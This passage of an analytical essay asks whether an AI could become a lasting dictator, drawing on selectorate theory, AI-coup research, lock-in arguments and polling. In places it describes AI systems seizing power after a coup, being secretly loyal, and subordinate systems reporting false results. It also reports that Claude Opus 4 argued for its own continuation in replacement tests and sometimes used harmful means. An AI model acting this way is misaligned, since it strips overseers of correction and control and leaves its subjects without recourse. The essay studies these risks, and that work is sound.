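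Politicians do not know exactly what civil servants think or do. This helps corrupt officials, but it also lets civil servants delay an abusive order or leak it to the press. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that AI is making officials easier to watch. It can combine records that governments used to keep in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

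A ruler who watches his helpers still needs them. As Lian (2026) puts it in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing". A camera can recognise everyone in a crowd of demonstrators, but somebody has to arrest them, and the regime's enforcers can still shirk, disobey or defect. The fate of Zero Trust supports Lian's point, since the officials it exposed still had enough power to get rid of it. Better monitoring reduces a dictator's dependence on his supporters but does not end it, which is a difference in degree.

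A ruler can go further by replacing the helpers. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist. She was pleased that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes. They would also never run onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has set a similar target for his government. However, newsreaders and permit clerks are much easier to replace than riot police, and they are less of a threat to a dictator.

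### The engineers who remain

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that a dictator can do without helpers. Engineers have to build, repair and retrain the machines, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing so honestly. They could change which threats the system flags, or delay a warning by a few hours while a rebel column drove towards the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and later auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. The guard got rid of Nero without killing him, by abandoning him for a rival.

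Selectorate theory explains why the engineers who maintain an advanced AI system would be expensive to keep loyal. A dictator can pay ordinary supporters little because he can replace them from a large pool, but few people can maintain such a system. The engineers are like a general who is one of only 20 people able to do the job. A challenger would need them as much as the dictator does, so they could expect to keep their places after a coup and would want less money to join it.

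Russia's government seems to understand the danger of losing such people. When IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service and exempted their firms from taxes. A given system may need only a few engineers to run it, but the government cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole profession content.

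Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves and will have to rent it from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky compares renting AI to the old practice of hiring foreign guards, who have no family ties to rival factions. Byzantine emperors hired the Varangians, and Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis. Unlike the Varangians, however, American AI companies have a powerful government behind them. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the order ended. A dictator who runs his state on AI rented from American companies therefore has less reason to fear his own officers but more reason to fear the US government.

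The engineers are essential only while AI systems need people to maintain them. If AI could maintain and retrain itself, the ruler would no longer need any human supporters.

### Soldiers that never refuse

Democracy also depends on supporters. Scott Alexander argues that it survives even when high officials secretly want to be tyrants, because they need soldiers to fight for them and workers to keep the economy going, and both groups believe in democratic rule. This protection disappears once AI does the fighting and the work.

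Alexander doubts that sharing AI out equally would restore the protection, because an army has to take orders from someone. A president who commands the machines can stage a coup at any time. If every order needs joint approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs, those few people could agree to rule together. In principle, a majority of voters could approve every order with private digital keys, but Alexander does not expect any government to set up such a system.

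Alexander proposes instead that the machines be loyal to democracy, so that they would refuse to join a coup no matter who ordered it. He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. That army is a mixed precedent, because it also overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Alexander admits that his proposal is already a form of handover, although he thinks it resembles the trust that people now place in human soldiers, "just more final". The machines are still an army if elected politicians or courts can correct their interpretation of the constitution. Otherwise they make some of the final decisions of government themselves, and the country is part of the way to having an artificial ruler.

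*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one person could acquire a completely loyal workforce without anyone intending to create a dictatorship. During a war scare, for example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey his orders, without anyone settling what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The paper also warns that a company's leaders could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that elected governments are not immune either, because repression with AI requires far fewer people.

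After an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines. In the example of the general, the chance of a lasting place under the challenger would fall from 1% to zero. A general who understood this ought to oppose automating the army while he still had some influence. He might help anyway if he thought a colleague would do it in his place.

Replacing people with machines also leaves fewer people who can object independently. *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, an essay by a business ethicist in Talking Points Memo, argues that democracies rely on many people in independent positions, such as an officer who can refuse an unlawful order or an analyst who reports something odd. If a plot involves 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of warning a journalist whatever the others do, the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. If it involves 1,000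 copies of one AI system that all react to the order in the same way, the chance is 1%. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would restore some of this independence, though not much if the suppliers trained their systems similarly.

### How much longer such a ruler would last

Technology may already be making dictatorships more secure. Facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years after 2000, Democracy Digest reports. They attribute part of the increase to digital tools, which governments use against mass protests. But the timing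 does not prove that technology caused the increase, and the figures are for whole regimes, which can outlast several rulers.

If the risk is constant, an average reign of ten years means a 10% chance of the reign ending each year, and an average of 25 years means a 4% chance. An automated state could in theory reduce a ruler's risk much further, because he would have few colleagues to plot against him and a crowd would have little hope of persuading the army to change sides. If the chance of his reign ending from any cause fell to 0.1% a year, a ruler who does not age would reign for 1,000 years on average (one divided by the annual risk, as in the discussion of Anders Sandberg's estimate).

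| Average reign | Ruler ages | Ruler does not age |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 12 years | 16 years |
| Automated state | About 30 years | 1,000 years |

The top row comes from Sandberg's estimate. The figure of 30 years assumes that a human takes power at 50, would die at 80, and faces the same 0.1% risk every year until then. The 0.1% is also an assumption, since no country has ever had an automated state.

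Agelessness alone adds four years to the average reign and automation alone adds about 18, but together they add 988. This is because agelessness helps a ruler most when little else is likely to end his reign. A twenty-year-old living under a ruler with both advantages would have only about a 6% chance of seeing that ruler fall within sixty years.

Foreign powers also remove rulers, including 8% of those in the most autocratic countries in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's earlier data. If rulers stay for 12 years on average, that is a risk of roughly 0.7% a year, which would by itself limit the average reign to about 150 years. To face a hazard of only 0.1% a year, a ruler would therefore have to be safe from other countries as well as from rivals and rebels.

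None of this arithmetic depends on the ruler being an AI. An ageless human with an automated state would also last 1,000 years, if the machines were equally loyal to him. But he would have to trust them, and an AI ruler might not have to. A human who has replaced all his soldiers and officials with one AI system has a single essential supporter. If that system has been hiding aims of its own, it could remove him. Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems could carry out a coup for someone and then seize power themselves.

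An artificial ruler would not need to worry about that system if it was the system itself. It could also check the engineers' work, or do it, whereas a human dictator would have to take their word. It might still have trouble with the thousands of other machines in its state, since being made of the same material does not guarantee that they have the same goals. Both an artificial ruler and an ageless human with the same automated state would be far more secure than any dictator in history, and the artificial ruler would probably be the more secure of the two because it is a machine, though nobody can yet calculate by how much.

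### Whether a lasting ruler would look after the country

A dictator who expects to stay in power may at least take better care of his country. The economist Mancur Olson, whose argument Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise, explained this by comparing rulers with bandits. A roving bandit takes everything in a village, because the next bandit will take anything he leaves. A bandit who settles there still lives by robbing the villagers, but he gains if they prosper, so he does better to take a share each year, protect them from other thieves and leave them enough to plant next year's crop.

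Suppose a ruler can spend 1 on a clinic that keeps workers healthy and so brings in an extra 0.1 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for only five years, he will get back 0.5 and lose half his money. A ruler who expects to rule forever and discounts the future at 3% a year would value the same income at 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3, and would build the clinic. At that discount rate, the clinic takes about twelve years to pay for itself.

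Most dictators do not know how long they have. The risk of losing office works like extra impatience, so the clinic is worth 0.1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the exit hazard:

- A ruler who can expect 12 years values it at 0.1/(0.03 + 0.083), or about 0.9, and does not build it.
- An ageless ruler who can expect 16 years values it at 0.1/(0.03 + 0.0625), or about 1.1, and just about does.
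- A ruler who can expect 1,000 years values it at 0.1/(0.03 + 0.001), or about 3.2.

A long life does not help if the ruler is impatient. A ruler who was certain to rule forever but discounted the future at 12% a year would value the clinic at only 0.8.

The evidence for Olson's argument is mixed. The finding that growth slows when a dictator can expect less time in power supports it. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that the longer a leader lasts, the worse off the average subject generally is. Dictators stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, but people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people in despotic societies. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they have been in power, and that corruption and other private rewards make up more of what they hand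 out.

These results are about the years a leader has already ruled, whereas Olson's argument is about the years still to come. Both could be true if a secure ruler has more reason to invest in the country but less need to buy anyone's support. Melnick and colleagues also find that time in office matters less than the size of the winning coalition, which is bad for the subjects of an automated state, where the coalition would be as small as possible.

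A more serious difficulty is that Olson's bandit looks after the villagers because he lives off their work. If machines grew the food, he would have no reason to care whether the villagers were healthy. Suppose automation cut the tax from people's work by 99%. The clinic would then bring in 0.001 a year, worth about 0.03 even to a ruler who reigns forever and discounts at 3%. The ruler might still build power stations, because the machines need them, but he would gain almost nothing from clinics.

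In selectorate theory's budget, the output of the ruler's machines belongs in R, the money that arrives without the citizens' work, along with oil and foreign aid. A ruler who depends on taxes has to be careful about suppressing free speech and assembly, because these freedoms make people more productive even though they also help them organise against him. A ruler with plenty of oil can suppress them without losing much revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this and found that when revolution threatens, governments with a large unearned income tend to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without one tend to provide more public goods and become more democratic.

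Some Gulf monarchies do share their oil wealth, giving citizens free health care and secure jobs, perhaps because even a rich king can be overthrown by an angry crowd or a disloyal guard. An automated army would weaken that reason for generosity too. Davidson and colleagues point out that strikes would also be useless if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

An ageless ruler would have longer to benefit from its subjects' prosperity, which strengthens Olson's incentive, but an automated economy would remove that incentive because the ruler would gain nothing from their prosperity. An artificial ruler might still help its subjects if it cared about them for their own sake, and so might a human dictator in the same position. But their welfare would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, without the self-interest that led some human tyrants to build roads and drain marshes.

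### What frightened people hide

Bueno de Mesquita joked that people tell a dictator he is doing a brilliant job whatever he does. The more people fear a ruler, the less truth reaches him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called "the dictator's dilemma." *The Limits Of Control* (Cvrk, 2026), a polemic against the Chinese Communist Party, gives the Chinese famine as an example. In 1958 and 1959, terrified local officials reported record harvests that did not exist. The government requisitioned grain based on these figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

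An artificial ruler could avoid that mistake. Satellites can measure crops, and harvesting machines can weigh them, so the ruler of an automated state wouldn't have to rely on reports from frightened officials. A human dictator with an automated state would have nearly the same advantage, although his engineers could still alter the figures before he saw them. Even without fear, reports could be misleading. If an artificial ruler rewarded its subordinate systems for good results, some of them might learn to report good results without achieving them.

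Finding out what people think is much harder than weighing grain. People may hide their real opinions behind public conformity, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". More surveillance can make this worse, since people perform when they know they are on camera. Cvrk argues that an AI trained on such behaviour would be very confident in a false picture of society. For similar reasons, an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article predicted that authoritarian countries would fall into an "AI-fueled spiral of delusion", according to MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*.

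Even with honest data, a ruler could not reliably identify enemies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. In a city of a million people where 100 are plotting a revolt, a system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. With a stricter threshold, it might flag only 100 innocent people but miss half of the plotters. The essay argues that rulers swing between the two errors because false alarms anger the public and missed threats frighten the government, citing China as an example.

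Officials can make the errors worse. In a single week in 2017, according to Cvrk, a policing system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and local officials sent most of them to camps because their superiors rewarded zeal. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou used a Covid health app to block travel to a protest by bank customers who had lost their savings. An artificial ruler with no human officials would not have careerists, but it would still have to choose a threshold for flagging people. If nobody could overthrow it, it could tolerate thousands of false alarms without danger to itself, and the mistakes would mainly hurt its subjects.

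A kind AI dictator would want to know about its mistakes. It could promise never to punish criticism, and it would probably be less vain than most human dictators, but its subjects could not enforce the promise. A farmer who thought that its new planting scheme would ruin the soil might keep quiet, just as he would have under Mao, because speaking up would be risky. An elected AI official would more easily find out that it was unpopular, because the farmer could vote against it in a secret ballot.

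## How permanent an artificial ruler would be

Musk's word "immortal" conflates three properties: not ageing, being impossible to destroy, and never changing in aims. A dictator could have any of them without the others. For example, a ruler that does not age can still be destroyed, and one that lasts a thousand years may have different aims by the end.

The bioethicist Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, distinguishes agelessness from true immortality. In Greek myth, Zeus made the Trojan prince Tithonus immortal but not ageless, so he kept shrivelling but could not die. Princess Bubblegum, in the cartoon *Adventure Time*, has looked eighteen for most of her 800 years, but an accident or an attack could kill her. An artificial mind would likewise be ageless but not immortal. Gibson thinks nothing could be truly immortal, because everything eventually runs down under the second law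 of thermodynamics.

An ageless ruler would not necessarily keep the same opinions. A man who stopped ageing would presumably still change his mind, and he might lose his faith or be influenced by a new friend. Benedictine monks, by contrast, have followed the same written rule for nearly 1,500 years, even though generations of them have died. People might be better off under an ageless tyrant who mellowed than under a line of mortal ones who all wanted the same thing.

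### Copies

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and the copy works as well as the original. Engineers can move the weights to new computers before the old ones wear out, but nobody can copy or move the contents of a brain.

Stored files pick up errors, but these are easy to repair. When two of three copies have a 1 in some position and the third has a 0, a program can restore the 1 by majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at that position, two or more will be wrong only about three times in a million, and extra copies make this rarer still. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who discuss these methods in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), think that with good error correction a file could survive for millions or even billions of years without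 a mistake.

Fires and floods can destroy whole computers, so the copies have to be in different places. Suppose an artificial ruler keeps three copies, and each has a 1% chance per year of being lost before anyone can repair it. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Repairs matter as much as the number of copies, because without them losses add up over the years.

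| Arrangement | Chance that every copy is gone within a century |
|---|---|
| One copy | 63% |
| Three copies, no repairs | 25% |
| Three copies, lost ones replaced every year | 0.01% |
| The same, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of a disaster that destroys all three | About 10% |

The last row no longer assumes that the copies fail independently. Three data centres on three continents may still run the same software, so one faulty update could wipe them all. A long power failure could spread from one grid to the next and stop repairs everywhere. An attacker who wants to destroy the ruler will strike every site at once. A fourth copy would cut the risk from independent losses to one in a hundred million, but would barely reduce a shared risk of 0.1% a year.

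The ruler could make itself safer by using different software and power supplies at each site. But an enemy could steal any of the copies and practise attacking it in private until an attack worked.

Finnveden and his co-authors are not very worried about natural disasters. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking its civilisation, and they point out that machines would be hardier than people. An asteroid or a supervolcano kills mostly by filling the sky with dust, which makes crops fail, and machines running on nuclear power would not need crops. They are less sure about hacking, because a world with very centralised power might be vulnerable to an attack that would do much less harm if power were spread out.

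Copies also protect an artificial ruler's existence better than they protect its power. To return to power, a copy stored in a vault would need computers, electricity and, above all, an army of machines that accepted its orders. Napoleon was in reasonable health when he arrived in exile on St Helena, and an artificial ruler might similarly survive its own overthrow intact but with no country to govern.

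### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century had been so brief. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan reasoned that if such regimes are bound to be short, they are terrible but don't threaten the whole human future, but if they were short by luck, a later one might avoid their mistakes and last longer.

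Caplan thought that succession was the key to a long-lived regime, and that it posed a dilemma for totalitarian states. In the excerpts he published on Bet On It as *What the Future Holds*, he explained that a state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously far behind. But what they learn demoralises them, and by the time they inherit power, they no longer believe in the system. He therefore most feared technology that solved the problem of succession and moves towards a world government, which would leave no outside world to learn about.

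He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1%, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither number deserves much weight, but even a 1% chance of a thousand years of totalitarian rule would be a serious risk.

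Caplan, in emphasizing succession, was interested in how long a ruler's ideas last. Anders Sandberg was measuring time in office when he estimated that ageless dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average. Finnveden and his co-authors mention both and leave the apparent conflict open. When leaders died in the Soviet Union and China, the party kept power, as most regimes do, but changed its policies. An ageless Mao might have added only a few years to the average reign and still prevented all of Deng's reforms.

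### Whether a machine's aims would stay the same

*AGI and Lock-in* in effect argues that AI could solve Caplan's problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues list what has brought down regimes so far: foreign armies, the deaths of leaders, inventions that favoured new values, and rebellion, often by the regime's own supporters. None of these would pose much threat to a sufficiently dominant institution staffed by loyal machines. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, they conclude, it could pursue almost any aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will do it.

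Keeping the machines loyal to the original aims is the difficult step. Error correction can preserve an AI's files, but an AI has to learn in order to govern, and in people, at least, learning tends to alter values as well as beliefs. If an AI's values are similarly mixed up with everything else it knows, new experience might shift them. Changes in the world can also make the original aims unclear. A ruler ordered to protect children, for example, may one day have to decide whether a digital copy of a child is a child.

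Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several remedies for drift. For a hard question, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling. Because the order in which it hears the arguments might affect its answer, the institution could brief many copies differently and have them debate. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some idea kept corrupting the copies, the institution could forbid them to think about it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy and technology altogether so that nothing new came up.

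The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar proposal in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and periodically reload the original AI to check that its successors were still faithful. He compares this to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, interpret the American constitution.

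Even if a government could consult its founders, they might not settle what its constitution meant. In 1791, when Congress debated whether the constitution allowed a national bank, Hamilton had proposed the bank and Madison argued that it was unconstitutional. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second one. The answer would therefore depend on which founder the government consulted, and from which year. Identical AI copies would all come from the same year, and the institution could always pick one answer and make everybody follow it. That would keep the regime consistent, whether or not the answer was what its founders had meant.

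MacAskill also imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him very closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Stalin wanted to be in charge, and each copy would have wanted to be in charge too, so the copies might not have cooperated. *AGI and Lock-in* warns of this problem with copied humans, whose aims are partly about themselves. A newly designed AI could have aims that mention no particular copy, such as enforcing a constitution, and ten thousand copies of it might cooperate. In this respect, an artificial ruler could be more permanent than an uploaded human one.

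The economist Robin Hanson has disagreed with MacAskill about immortals, writing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "mere immortality" seemed far from sufficient to make values stable. A reader added that a ruler might reason its way to new values. Someone who believes that murder is wrong and that soldiers may kill will sooner or later notice the tension, and then either give up one of the beliefs or find a deeper principle that explains both. A thoughtful ruler with thousands of years to reflect would notice many such tensions. Banning philosophy would prevent this, but it would also make the ruler rather stupid.

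Even the proponents are unsure. Finnveden and his co-authors are confident in their arguments about storing information and resisting attack, but less certain that aims would stay fixed, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky had made lasting lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

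### Becoming permanent by stages

A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then for forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this leads to permanence depends on how quickly the danger to the regime shrinks.

Suppose the government has a 90% chance of getting through each stage. Its chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With more stages, the chance keeps falling towards zero. Suppose instead that the risk of failure halves each time, from 10% in the first stage to 5% in the next and then 2.5%. The chance of survival falls at first but levels off at about 81%, however many stages follow, so the government would probably never fall.

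A ruler who faces a constant yearly risk of losing power, however small, will eventually lose it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, which gives an average reign of 1,000 years, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. To rule forever, a dictator would have to keep reducing the risk, and may eventually run out of ways to do so. Finnveden and his co-authors list alien civilisations among the few things that could still overthrow a dominant institution, and no amount of planning would remove them.

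### How long AI models last now

Today's AI models do not look permanent. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of the company's models and their retirement dates, Claude Opus 4.1 had a version date of 5 August 2025 and was retired exactly a year later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. The five most recent Opus models have earliest retirement dates roughly two months apart, which suggests that new versions arrive about that often. Any of the long-serving dictators in the political scientists' data ruled for longer than the Claude family has existed.

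Anthropic retired its older Claude models, which do not age, because better ones were available and it did not want to pay to keep the old ones running. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in line with their number. In it, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The retired Claudes are a small, harmless example of minds that were replaced but survived in storage.

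A ruler that controlled its own electricity supply could refuse to retire. But if other countries had better AI, a ruler that never upgraded would fall behind them, much as the Kremlin would have if it had kept its future leaders ignorant of the West. If it did upgrade, each new version might want something slightly different. This is Caplan's dilemma, with new software in place of young party officials. As in his case, ruling the whole world would remove the dilemma, because an AI with no foreign rivals could go without upgrading indefinitely.

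Frequent upgrades make a ruler's original aims less likely to survive. Suppose a ruler replaces itself six times a year, and each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping the original aims. After a century, or 600 versions, the chance that those aims have survived is about 55%. After a thousand years it is about one in 400. At the same odds per upgrade, a ruler that upgraded once a decade would have about a 90% chance of keeping its aims for a thousand years.

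A figure of 99.9% may not be realistic. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Other researchers at Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas that resembled a particular test. The model did better on that test but misbehaved as much as before in separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, carried over to new situations much better.

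A model's values can also depend on earlier stages of its training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values if they had previously been trained on documents discussing different statements of how they should behave. A ruler that gave its successor the same final training it had received could therefore still end up with a successor that disagreed with it.

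This evidence is about instilling aims in a model or passing them on to a new one. A model stays the same if nobody changes its weights. So the poor state of alignment training makes an artificial ruler less likely to preserve its builders' aims, but no less likely to preserve some set of aims. The builders might try to lock in a humane constitution and instead lock in something else that had looked the same in every test.

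Methods for checking an AI's intentions would also have to improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch a model's bad intentions by reading what it writes. His team is working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity directly. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on tools of this kind, but predicts that AI would do much of the inspecting. Present failures are weak evidence about what a civilisation with such AI could manage in a century, let alone a million years.

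### The same ruler or the next one

If an artificial ruler installs a new version of itself, it is not obvious whether the old ruler is still in power. Gibson discusses a similar question about changes to an AI's code before anyone switches it on. He thinks engineers can change the colour of its display without creating a different AI, but a sufficiently radical change might produce a new entity. He is unsure whether making it mortal would do so. Changing what a ruler wants seems at least as radical as making it mortal, while making it faster at arithmetic seems to leave the same ruler in power.

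Who chooses the new version matters more to the people it rules. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considered kings who hold power for life but cannot name their successors. He argued that if others are known to have the right to give the crown away after the king dies, they held the sovereignty all along. By that reasoning, Anthropic is sovereign over Claude, because it decides when each model retires and recommends a replacement to its customers. It interviews models before they retire and records their preferences about future models, but it has not committed to acting on them.

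An artificial ruler would presumably decide for itself whether to be replaced, and it might accept a replacement that shared its aims. Few human dictators have cared more about their party's programme than about their own survival. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when the new model did not share its values. When the scenario left it no ethical way to object, it sometimes resorted to harmful means.

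Human dictators have reason to fear their heirs, but an artificial ruler could build its heir in private, test it in thousands of simulated crises and delete it if it seemed too eager to take over. Old versions of the ruler might be a greater threat. In 1605 an impostor took the throne in Moscow by claiming to be a dead son of Ivan the Terrible. If a faction of engineers got hold of last year's copy of an artificial ruler, they could announce that the current version had betrayed its founding principles. Unlike the impostor, the copy would be what it claimed to be, and the accusation might be true.

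### The king who never dies

Succession allowed states to outlive their rulers long before computers existed. Hobbes called the state an artificial man and said it needed an "artificial eternity of life", by which he meant an order of succession. Without one, he thought, a monarch's subjects would fall back into war every time the monarch died.

English lawyers got the same result by saying the king had two bodies. His natural body could fall ill, grow senile or die, but his political body could not. In 1561 judges upheld a lease that Edward VI had granted as a boy, reasoning that the king, as king, was never under age. In the 1760s William Blackstone wrote, "Henry, Edward, or George may die; but the king survives them all." This was partly wishful, since the death of a monarch used to dissolve Parliament, and the last traces of that rule survived until 1867.

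An artificial ruler would itself be immortal, which works in almost the opposite way to the immortality that the lawyers attributed to the monarch's office. In law, Charles III holds the same office as Elizabeth I. But Elizabeth sent Peter Wentworth, a member of Parliament, to the Tower for urging her to settle the succession, and Charles could not do that. The English monarchy has lasted partly because it gave up nearly all its power. Other old institutions kept their names while their members reinterpreted the founding documents. Many that neither gave up power nor reinterpreted their documents have disappeared. Companies also decay, as another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out, when the founders leave and their replacements grow complacent.

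We cannot infer much from the great age of some institutions about whether a ruler with fixed aims and full power could last. MacAskill suggests the American founders may have made some of their values last for a very long time, but he says those values survived "in modified but recognisable form". People born after the founders wrote did much of the modifying.

A mortal ruler's death lets a government change course without anyone in power having to admit a mistake. Deng could bring back markets while Mao's portrait stayed up over Tiananmen Square. An ageless Mao would have had to repudiate his own policies, which he had rarely been willing to do. An heir has also grown up among people younger than the old ruler, so even one with a very sheltered education has heard different songs and worried about different wars.

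An artificial ruler would outlive generation after generation of its subjects. After 250 years, it would be applying aims from a world that none of them remembered. MacAskill raises the disturbing possibility that the ruler could close this gap by designing subjects who share its aims. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers could choose what they want, and with enough technology a ruler could also choose what human children want. MacAskill expects that the population of such a dictatorship would mostly approve of it because they had been designed to, so it would need no secret police. He also recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a ruler that shaped each generation to agree with it would stop that progress.

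An AI could in principle change its mind without anybody having to die. Its aims could include a rule for revising them, and Finnveden and his co-authors say that a good institution might resist all change except from sources it endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Most human dictators revise their aims very little, so a ruler that responded to good arguments would be a great improvement.

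But somebody would have to judge whether the ruler had been persuaded by good arguments or corrupted. Suppose the English had built an artificial ruler in 1700 and kept copies of the original to check it for drift. Slavery was legal throughout their colonies, and few of them thought it should be banned. If the ruler had concluded in 1750 that slavery was an abomination, a copy from 1700 might well have reported a fault and restored the earlier version. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, when everyone who had been an adult in 1700 was dead.

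## Whether people could consent to an artificial ruler and later remove it

A country could hold a referendum before giving power to an artificial ruler, whereas Stalin never asked the Soviet people whether they wanted a dictator. Voters might agree, since some people already tell pollsters that they would like AI to govern them. In that case nobody would have imposed the ruler on them, but it would still be a dictator if they later changed their minds and could not remove it.

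### What people tell pollsters

One in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that the Spanish university polled 2,500 adults. In 2021 the university published the 51% figure that Lechterman quotes. The two polls asked different questions, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that support doubled.

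IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 people in January 2021. It asked how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data "to maximise your interests". Among European respondents, 16% were strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 60% among people aged 25 to 34, but most people in Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain were opposed.

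The university's summary describes this as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", but the question was only about giving an algorithm some of the seats. The remaining human members could presumably take those seats back. Respondents were also told that the algorithm would serve their interests, which a sceptic would doubt. In the same survey, only about a third wanted an AI rather than a civil servant to decide on their own welfare payments or work visa.

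People seem to like the idea much less when the AI is clearly in charge of them. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% of 3,010 adults surveyed in ten European countries in October 2025 preferred "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes" to a flawless AI boss. A boss is not a government, and the list of countries had changed a little since 2021, so this doesn't show that Europeans have turned against AI politicians. But the result is striking because the question ruled out the usual worry that the AI would make mistakes.

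*Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), an interview with Claude about how it would govern, describes a recent poll by the American firm Blue Rose Research. Two-thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", with every comfort but little control. Marvin Minsky thought humans would be lucky to get roughly that future. Six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. Koenfucius does not give the sample size. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the firm of designing an earlier AI survey to find messages that help the Democratic Party. That criticism does not apply to the question about pets, although comparing people to dogs probably made some respondents more likely to reject that life.

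A larger majority, about eight in ten American adults, think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Someone could hold that view and still want a few algorithms in parliament. So the 51% is weak evidence that people would consent to an artificial ruler, and the other polls suggest most would refuse.

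### Albania's AI minister

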